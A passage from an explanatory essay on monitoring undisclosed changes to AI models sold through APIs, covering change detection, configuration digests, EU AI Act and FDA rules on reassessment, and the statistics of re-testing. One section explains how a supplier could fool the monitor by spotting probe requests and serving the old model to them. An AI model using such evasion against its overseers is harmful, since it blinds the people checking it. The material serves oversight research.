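Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model served by one company, so the same model served by two companies counts as two endpoints. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Years of tracking, all endpoints added up | Endpoints |
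|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The average is nearly one change per endpoint per year, about as often as an airline pilot under 40 has a medical. This is probably an undercount because, to avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was also far above the endpoint's usual level. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so hourly monitoring would have missed many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

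The differences between companies are less certain, because Azure's rate rests on two changes and Crusoe's on one. OpenAI's pinned versions went 6.9 years without a change, which is encouraging for their users but still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes a year.

Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been trivial. At Chutes, one model's tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means someone altered how the software turns numbers into text. But at Crusoe, a different token became the most likely reply. Chauvin and colleagues call the changes undisclosed, but they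 don't describe checking each one against the companies' release notes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Each company runs such a model with its own software and chips, and can compress or replace it, so customers can't assume it is the same everywhere, even though the published weights are fixed. A hospital that downloaded the weights and tested them itself would learn little about the copy it rents.

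### Watching for broken ties

Log-probability tracking works only if the supplier returns log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) did so. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a second method, B3IT, which needs only the text of the answers (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the most probable start to the model's reply. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. Suppliers usually let customers set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. With a border input, however, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide between the tied tokens, and the reply varies. Even a slight change in the weights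 will usually break the tie, and the model will then pick the same token every time.

In their mathematical argument, as the temperature falls towards zero, the signal from a small change in the weights vanishes relative to the noise if the prompt has a single leading token, but grows without limit if there is a tie, for almost any direction of weight change. In theory exact ties should never occur, but they are common in practice because computers round their numbers.

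The examiner first sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produce different replies. Five such prompts are enough. The examiner records 50 replies to each as a reference, and each later check needs only three replies per prompt.

Combining the five prompts keeps false alarms down without many more requests, even with only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three replies to a prompt will be the same a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even though nothing has changed. If the replies are independent, the chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

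B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine small models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The method in this form cannot test the rest, including two whose provider hides the model's reasoning and therefore the first token. Border inputs for one model do not work for another, so the examiner has to search again for each model.

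On a smaller scale, Chauvin and colleagues actually monitored 53 endpoints, checking each once a day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study, although three weeks is a short time and the endpoints were different. One of the eight changes has a confirmed cause. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected a seven-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral to a newer one twice the size, and said so in its public changelog. Two others involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected six days earlier, and other providers may have made the same swap.

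### How a supplier could defeat the monitor

Both methods depend on sending short, unusual requests, which a supplier could learn to recognise. It could answer them with the old model, or from a stored list of old replies, while giving everyone else the new model. Chauvin and colleagues think this is unlikely because being caught would hurt a supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

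A supplier can also obstruct monitoring without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models. Requests for a single token still worked on OpenAI's own service.

The monitor can also miss changes made by honest suppliers, because many changes affect only certain conversations. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and Fable 5's hidden filter acted only on requests about building AI. Sending the letter "x" to the API as a fresh conversation would have revealed neither. A hospital would need to send probes that resemble its own work, such as a few fixed patient records, through the same software its doctors use.

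### A name for the certificate

A pilot's medical certificate carries the pilot's name so that an inspector can check that it belongs to the person in the cockpit. A name such as "Claude Sonnet 4" or "GPT-4o" on an AI certificate would not allow the same check, because the cases above show that a system can change while its name stays the same. The certificate could instead carry a configuration digest, a short code that is computed from the system's whole configuration and changes if any part of it does.

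Software engineers already use codes called hashes to check that a downloaded file is intact. A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. For an AI system, the supplier would compute a code for each part of the configuration, list the codes, and compute one more code from the list. The final code identifies the configuration, and the list shows which part has changed. A supplier could publish the final code without revealing the model's weights.

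A digest would tie the certificate more tightly than a name does. A pilot who has had a stroke still has the name on the certificate, which is why the law needs a separate rule for illness. An AI system with new weights would no longer match its certificate, and a hospital's computer could refuse to use it until someone had approved the new code. (Carmakers already use software identifiers for a related purpose.)

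This check is weak because the supplier computes the code and could hide a change by sending the old one. 商傳媒 reports calls for every answer to carry a statement signed by the hardware, with the model's identifier, hashes of the weights and system prompt, and the precision at which the weights are stored. The signing key would be built into the chip, so the supplier couldn't easily forge the signature. It is also possible to prove mathematically that a given model produced a given answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster technique exists, but it also depends on the supplier's cooperation.

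The proposed signed statement would have exposed the GPT-4o update, the Grok edits and OpenAI's rerouting. It leaves out settings, filters and serving software, so it would not have covered the Claude Code setting, the Claude Code bug or the faults on Anthropic's servers. A digest of the whole configuration would cover them, but it would change much more often, because every security patch and corrected spelling mistake would produce a new one. A supplier that runs one model on three kinds of chip would also have at least three valid digests for it at the same time, and the certificate would have to list them all.

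### A change is not a diagnosis

Log-probability tracking, B3IT and digests can detect that a system has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. A faster chip, a repaired fault and a dangerous update would all trigger the same alarm. The size of the signal is also a poor guide to safety, since a large shift in how a model responds to "x" may leave the drug doses it gives unchanged, while a small shift may alter them. Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a cheap first check that should prompt a proper investigation when it detects a change. Someone must still decide which changes legally require a new assessment.

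Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users would miss important changes if they were told about every change, and that a doctor handling an emergency has no time to read release notes. They propose telling users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Setting that threshold requires measuring performance before and after the change, and a digest does not measure performance.

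An unchanged digest can also be falsely reassuring, because it covers only the system and not its surroundings. If a hospital's laboratory starts reporting results in different units, the dosing assistant's code still matches its certificate, but the doses may be wrong.

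## Which changes require a new assessment

If a pilot has a heart attack, the regulator may suspend the medical certificate and an examiner may later restore it, but the pilot remains the same person in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, an important enough update turns an AI system into a legally new one, which needs a new assessment.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of an emergency department whose AI system sorts patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory outbreak that mainly affects older people, the supplier retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce age bias and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations for different patients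 have become interchangeable. The supplier insists the system is still the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario adapts a philosophical account of what makes an artefact the same one over time. An AI system remains the same system if it keeps its function, the list of requirements that define its proper functioning (accuracy, fairness and so on), and its overall success in meeting them. The triage system fails this test unless the supplier's documentation provided for the changes in advance. Because the test doesn't depend on a system's parts, a system could remain the same even if all its weights were replaced. It would become a new one if the hospital gave it a different job, even with its weights unchanged.

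The condition about overall success is the weak point. Taken literally, it means that any improvement creates a new system. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much overall success can change before the system counts as new, and couldn't derive that threshold from philosophy.

Unlike a pilot, software can be copied, and the supplier in the example has sold its system to twelve institutions. If one hospital's engineers alter their copy and it starts to fail, it is unclear whether that finding also applies to the other eleven. Ferrario points out that the AI Act contains no explicit criterion for when two copies count as the same system.

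### What European law counts as a new system

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. This procedure is called a conformity assessment.

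A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, quoted by Ferrario, defines this as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under recital 128, in the Act's preamble, the modified system should be "considered to be a new AI system". *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires reassessment even if the current user keeps the modified system and nobody sells it again.

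The definition covers a change only if compliance is "affected", which may be impossible to know before someone tests the new version. The preamble covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider could apply that wording before testing. But the definition is binding, and the preamble only guides its interpretation.

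Planned changes are exempt. Article 43 makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes. The provider's original paperwork therefore determines how much a system can change later without a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, calls this a strategic choice, since a broader initial assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess. (The think tank CERRE published his paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would have to live with the rules.)

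Schnurr shows how quickly it becomes unclear whether a change is a substantial modification. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if it only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same.

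The Commission's general guide to product rules defines a substantial change more narrowly than the Act does. Schnurr explains that, under the guide, a change must also create a new kind of hazard or raise the level of risk. An update that made the retailer's tool fairer would literally affect its compliance, but it would not count as substantial under the guide.

In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Until providers have them, they must largely decide for themselves which changes require a new assessment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with items for the provider's own definition of a relevant change and for how the provider distinguishes one from a minor change.

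Vague rules about which changes require a new assessment also make it easier for companies to avoid one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might adjust a system through its prompts instead of fine-tuning the model, then argue that it hasn't modified the system substantially. Changing the prompts could have the same effect on behaviour as fine-tuning.

A numerical threshold would be harder to dispute, but it might measure the wrong thing. For general-purpose AI models, which the Act regulates separately, the Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The computing power used for a modification is a poor guide to its effect. The overnight edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, for example, required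 no training.

### When the European rules apply, and to whom

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

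Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid improving old products. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, but its first major update would make it subject to the rules.

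Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in aircraft, cars and, since the amendment, machinery, and the rule on substantial modification isn't one of them. Cars, for instance, have their own rules on software updates.

### An expiry date for few systems

Certificates under the Act also expire. *Article 44* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits them to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems in the eight listed areas, and the provider must have the system reassessed to extend one. If the examining body finds before a certificate expires that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

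These limits apply only to certificates from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, must assess their own systems instead. Providers in the eighth area, biometrics (such as face recognition), may do so only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body.

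The five-year limit applies more widely. AI in a regulated product generally counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. Even so, the 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers may skip the outside body if the product's own law offers a procedure without one and they have applied the relevant standards.

A recruitment tool that passes its maker's own assessment in 2028 could therefore still be in use in 2040 without a second assessment, as long as nobody substantially modifies it. Its maker must monitor its performance but doesn't have to reassess it on a fixed schedule. By contrast, a British motorist must sign a new health declaration at least every three years from the age of 70. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, which would bring them under the four-year limit too.

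### Approving changes before they happen

In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve future changes to medical devices in advance. The device maker gets approval for a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes with tests and pass marks. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early version with two parts, a list of expected changes and a protocol for making them safely. The FDA's guidance, finalised for AI in December 2024, adds a risk assessment.

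Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first products with such a plan. The software guides nurses without specialist training in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA requires makers of this type of product to specify the size at which a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the measurements and pass marks for testing smaller changes.

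Under the current guidance, a plan works as follows:

1. The maker describes each planned change precisely enough to test it. For software like Caption Guidance, one might be retraining the model on images from a newer ultrasound probe. The product must keep its intended use.
2. The maker writes a protocol for each change. It covers where the new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass and by what margin, and how users will learn about it.
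3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and what they would do in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the maker carries out a planned change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes every test, the maker can release it without a new application. If the version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

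Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan requires 90% of pictures to be usable overall and 85% among patients with obesity. The retrained version scores 94% overall but 82% among patients with obesity. It must not be released, even if the old version scored only 91% overall.

Under the US rule for most moderate-risk devices, a change outside the plan needs a new application if it "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. Like the European preamble, the rule doesn't require proof that anything has got worse.

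The FDA reviews every change plan before approving it. The European exemption for planned changes looks similar, but in most of the AI Act's listed areas the provider writes and approves its own plan, and later decides whether a change was within it.

An approved training procedure can also produce a model that falls below the required standard. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect false answers, using 36 recipes, each a fixed combination of model, data and training method. They ran each recipe 59 times, changing only the random starting conditions. If none of 59 runs fails, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. With one recipe, most versions scored about 0.97, but roughly one run in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, which looks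 the same as a working detector finding no errors.

A regulator that approved this recipe based on one good run would therefore be approving a process that fails a fifth of the time. The maker has to test every retrained version before release, as the FDA's procedure requires. Choi and colleagues also searched the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models for failure rates and found none.

### Frozen models in aviation

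Aviation regulators have so far avoided most of the difficulty by concentrating on models that stop learning before approval. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes those that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA formally proposed detailed specifications, starting with AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The US aviation regulator's 2024 roadmap makes a similar distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system can go through safety checks as a finished design, but the roadmap treats keeping a system safe while it learns in flight as a separate problem.

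A frozen model can still be updated, but each new version is a change to the aircraft's design. Under US rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness, such as weight, strength, reliability and handling, and major otherwise. Minor changes still need approval, but they can go through a simpler procedure.

Aviation also has an identity test. A manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's basic design, if a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to recheck almost the whole design. The threshold is very high. Boeing's 737 received its type certificate in 1967. The 737 MAX entered service 50 years later, with different engines and new flight-control software, under an amended version of the same certificate.

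### One replaced model under three sets of rules

Suppose the maker of a hospital dosing assistant rents a language model from a supplier. The supplier replaces it with a newer model under the same name and tells nobody. The assistant gets better at doses for adults but worse at doses for infants. Its maker has made no changes and doesn't suspect that the assistant now performs differently.

**European Union.** If the high-risk rules already applied, this would probably be a substantial modification, because nobody planned it and worse doses for infants affect the system's compliance with the accuracy requirements. The definition doesn't depend on what the maker knows, so the duty to reassess could arise without anyone noticing. Schnurr leaves open a similar case, in which the vendor itself replaces the model, because the answer depends on which changes the initial assessment anticipated.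 Writing "the supplier may replace the model" into that assessment would be worthless without tests, and the maker can't test a replacement it doesn't know about.

The 2026 amendment partly addresses this. It requires the supplier and the maker to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply, and breaching this duty can lead to a fine. A sensible agreement would require notice before any replacement. Under the Act, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system also replaces the original provider as its provider. Read literally, this rule could transfer legal responsibility for a medical product to the supplier when it updates its own model, though it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

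**United States.** If the assistant counts as a medical device, its maker remains responsible for it. A change control plan would not help, since the maker hasn't run the tests that a plan requires. A different language model could significantly affect safety, so the maker would probably need a new application. The FDA's quality rules are meant to prevent unannounced changes by suppliers. Since February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard under which device makers should, where applicable, have a written agreement that suppliers will announce changes before making them. However, the standard covers only changes that affect whether the purchased item still meets the maker's specifications, and the supplier, which may know nothing about infant doses, has to judge which changes do.

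**Aviation.** The same model could be part of a cockpit system that suggests where to land in an emergency, though language models are a long way from routine approval for such work. Under US rules, an aircraft is airworthy only if it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. If the model is replaced with an unapproved one, the aircraft no longer conforms, so the airline may not fly it, even if the new model is better.

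The medical rules in both places let the hospital keep using the assistant until someone discovers the replacement and judges it significant. Under the aviation rule, by contrast, an unapproved change is enough to ground the aircraft. That rule also relies on approved parts staying the same, so a model that a supplier can replace remotely would be hard to fit into the system.

### Every change, or only significant ones?

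Test results apply only to the version tested, and the case for reassessing after every change builds on this point. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, applies it to material changes. But nobody can reliably predict which edits to an AI system are material, so the safest rule is to treat every edit as material. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes such a rule for the AI Act, under which any change to a system's configuration digest would count as a substantial modification. A computer could enforce the rule, and a company could not avoid reassessment by editing a prompt instead of the weights.

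One objection to requiring a new assessment whenever the digest changes is the volume of work, since even trivial edits change it. If a full assessment took two weeks and the digest changed three times a week, one product would need six assessors working without a break. Security fixes would wait in the queue while attackers exploited the flaws. Suppliers would probably release fewer updates, and systems would become outdated as the conditions they work in changed.

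Frequent testing also creates a less obvious problem, which deVadoss himself describes. Any test based on a sample sometimes passes a system that should fail. If the chance of that is 5%, and a company submits 20 unacceptable versions over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A company could exploit this by resubmitting a bad version with trivial edits until it passed.

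To see how strict the tests would have to be, deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification, each testing a new version on 400 cases. Acceptable versions failed 2% of the time, and unacceptable ones failed 5% of the time, which was the limit.

| Rule for the permitted error | At least one wrong approval in 24 rounds | Acceptable versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every test | 23% | 94% |
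| Halved after every test | 1% | 21% |
| Shrinks with use, partly restored by each approval | 34% | 92% |

Halving the permitted error prevents almost all wrong approvals, but by the later rounds it also rejects nearly every good version. The last rule allows some wrong approvals but keeps them to a small share of all approvals, about 3% in the simulation, and deVadoss suggests that regulators may care more about that share than about preventing every wrong approval. The risk is mainly from versions that fall just short of the standard. When the unacceptable versions failed 8% of the time instead of 5%, hardly any were approved under any of the rules.

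Human medicine supports a more selective approach. A pilot with a cold doesn't need a new medical, and examiners couldn't keep up if every minor illness required one. But it's often unclear whether an AI update is significant until it has been tested. The first tests didn't clearly reveal the problems with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update or Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers. If a developer has to test a change thoroughly to find out whether it is minor, exempting minor changes saves little work.

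Traditional aviation software has less of this problem because engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, so they can often work out which functions a change might affect. Nobody can trace an infant's dose to particular weights in a language model, but an analysis done before testing can still establish what kind of change it is, and that may be enough to start with.

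Europe's list of seven events for pilots depends on what has happened, not on how serious it seems. An equivalent list for AI could include new weights, a loosened safety filter, access to a new tool and a new group of patients. Schnurr proposes something similar, with published examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and points to EU guidance on medical software that combines such examples with a flowchart. The AI list would only have to ensure that someone other than the maker is told about each change, without predicting the harm it might cause.

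Any list of changes that require a new assessment will have gaps. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt looked harmless and might not have been on such a list. Quick automatic tests after every change could catch some of these cases, as long as passing them doesn't count as a full assessment.

### Many small changes

A rule that exempts minor changes can allow a large one in instalments. Suppose that a change to the dosing assistant counts as significant if it raises the rate of dangerous doses by more than 10%. The maker releases ten updates, each of which raises the rate by 9%. None of them requires a new assessment, but together they multiply the rate by

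1.09¹⁰ = 2.37

The remedy is to compare each version with the last one an examiner assessed, not with its immediate predecessor. The second update would then exceed the limit, since 1.09² is about 1.19. The AI Act's definition refers back to the initial conformity assessment, which is the right baseline, but it refers only to "a change", so it is unclear whether a series of changes counts as one.

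American law guards against one version of this problem. Makers can bring many medical devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older product. If the older product has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, changes could accumulate from one product to the next.

An expiry date would also limit the drift, because the examiner would eventually test the whole system, however small each change had been. Most uses listed in the AI Act have no such date. A rule that requires reassessment after a change also can't easily cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps using other software, if they adapt as they work. An agent that accumulates memories of past cases may behave differently after six months without any single event that counts as an update. *AI Agents Under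 EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

An update to one product can also affect others that use its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its system under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the second vendor never tested its alarm system with such scores. The alarm system may start to miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it and its certificate is still valid.

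## How much re-testing an update requires

When a change requires a new assessment, someone has to decide how many tests the new version must pass. Checking for rare failures can take so many tests that the supplier releases another update before they are finished. The examiner then has to decide how much of the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one.

### Counting trials without a failure

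Suppose an examiner wants to show that a dosing assistant suggests a dangerous dose in less than 1% of requests. The simplest test is to run a set of independent cases and require the assistant to pass all of them. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time passes one case with probability 0.99 and all *n* cases with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 cases. If the assistant passes all 299, the examiner can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

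For any failure rate *t*, the number of failure-free cases needed is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *t* is small, this is roughly 3 divided by *t*. Ruling out one failure in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases. Ruling out one failure in a million hours, the hourly risk that the 1% rule allows an airline pilot, takes about 3 million hours.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If someone produces 300 cases by rewording 30 patient records, they may reveal little more than the original 30. (The cases must also resemble real use.)

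A good system can also easily fail the test. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The examiner could allow one failure, but would then need 473 cases to support the same conclusion.

Sometimes each trial is an entire training run. Choi and colleagues calculate that a developer needs 459 runs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a training recipe produces a bad model less than 1% of the time. That many runs may be feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

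### Updates that outpace the test

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, takes about 300 days to cover 3 million hours. If the supplier updates the software every month and each update resets the count, no version accumulates more than about 300,000 hours. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above one per 100,000 hours, but the examiner wanted a standard ten times stricter.

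The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research institute. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

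Fleets have grown since then, when Google's had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. By 2020 its successor Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If each of the almost 4,000 vehicles that Waymo recalled in June 2026 drove 200 miles a day (an assumed figure), they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. Distance is now less of an obstacle, but the software would have to stay the same for that year because, as *Certified Control* (2021) points out, any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles.

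Less serious failures are easier to test for because they are more common. For reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same fleet would drive in about five days. An examiner could check the injury rate after every update and the death rate over several versions, assuming that a version that causes few injuries will also cause few deaths.

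### Better on average, worse on some cases

Recent measurements show that an update can have a higher average score than its predecessor and still be less safe.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of commercial and open models judge how well a text answers a search query, and compared the results with human judgements. They used the same two prompts for every version. With one of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that 3.1 had got right. Some updates reduced average agreement. With the same prompt and one set of queries, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 36%, but with the other prompt GPT-5 Mini did better. A customer who had tuned a prompt for the older model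 would therefore have needed to test the new one with that prompt.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found much larger losses on hard questions. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the small open model Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5, yet it failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On school mathematics problems, where both models were strong, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

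Some of those losses may be due to chance, since Sheng and Lu recorded only one answer per question, and where a model answers inconsistently, any change to it can change the answer. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Between the same two generations of Qwen, 15.3% of questions showed a reliable improvement and 12.7% a reliable decline, with a net gain of 2.8 points. Chance could still have produced that many declines, but the changes varied by subject, with Qwen3 improving in economics, physics and psychology and getting worse in law. Cacioli also found that asking each question once missed 42% of the changes that repeated asking revealed in a pair of Llama models, though the paper's totals for that pair are inconsistent.

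For a hospital, the danger is that the losses fall on one group of patients. deVadoss calculates how easily an overall test can miss this. In his example, applied here to the dosing assistant, infants make up 1% of requests. The assistant fails on 15% of infants and 2% of everyone else, and the limit is 5%. A test on 400 ordinary requests would include about four infants, and the assistant would have an 85% chance of passing. To test infants separately and give an acceptable assistant an 80% chance of passing, an examiner needs 312 infant cases. Finding that many would take 31,200 ordinary requests, but only the 312 are needed if the hospital can pick out infants' records.

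*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method that reduces such losses in image classification without lowering accuracy. Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model available and sending it the 10% of questions where a regression looked most likely. In three trials, signals that compared the two versions caught 27% to 31% of the new errors. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

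### What evidence can carry over

If an update only corrects a spelling mistake, discarding everything known about the old version is wasteful. Engineers can reuse old evidence in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that someone has to justify.

The least demanding option is a set of targeted regression tests. The examiner reruns the cases that the change might affect, along with every case that has caused trouble before. This works if engineers know what the change can affect, which they often do when a laboratory tool starts reporting different units, but not when the supplier replaces the model's weights. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions probably cannot support reliability claims for machine-learned components, because the components' behaviour is too hard to explain.

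The examiner can also run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests and show users only the old version's answers. Suppose the two agree on 29,400 of 30,000 requests. Doctors then need to review only the 600 disagreements. If they find that the new version has broken none of the cases the old one handled correctly, then by the formula above it probably breaks fewer than about one in 10,000 such cases. But the comparison doesn't check the old version's record, because a mistake that both versions make never appears among the disagreements. The supplier may also have already retired the old version, which would make the comparison impossible.

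Simulation lets a developer replay years of driving overnight, including dangerous situations that would be unethical to stage. Kalra and Paddock recommended it in 2016 as one way around the number of miles that road testing would require. The method relies on the simulator reproducing whatever makes the system fail. A simulated camera that never gets dirty, for example, will not show how a new version handles a dirty lens.

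Zhao and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a simple safety system, separate from the AI, can stop the car. If that system prevents most accidents and the update doesn't alter it, the car's overall failure rate may change little. This assumes that the new AI makes the kinds of mistakes the old safety system can catch.

The most formal approach is Bayesian. An assessor starts with a level of confidence before the test and adjusts it as evidence arrives. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers are 90% sure before road testing that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues assume that if the engineers are wrong, the car is slightly worse than a human.

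After 69 million miles without a death, the argument runs as follows:

1. The odds that the car is safe began at 9 to 1.
2. A safe car would almost certainly have driven that far without a death.
3. The worse car would have done so with a probability of about 0.47.
4. The odds are now 9 to 0.47, or about 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

The engineers therefore need 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If they had been only 10% sure at the start, they would have needed 476 million. The reduction comes from their initial confidence, so they must be able to justify that confidence with evidence such as a verified safety system.

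Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company releases version B. How much testing B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

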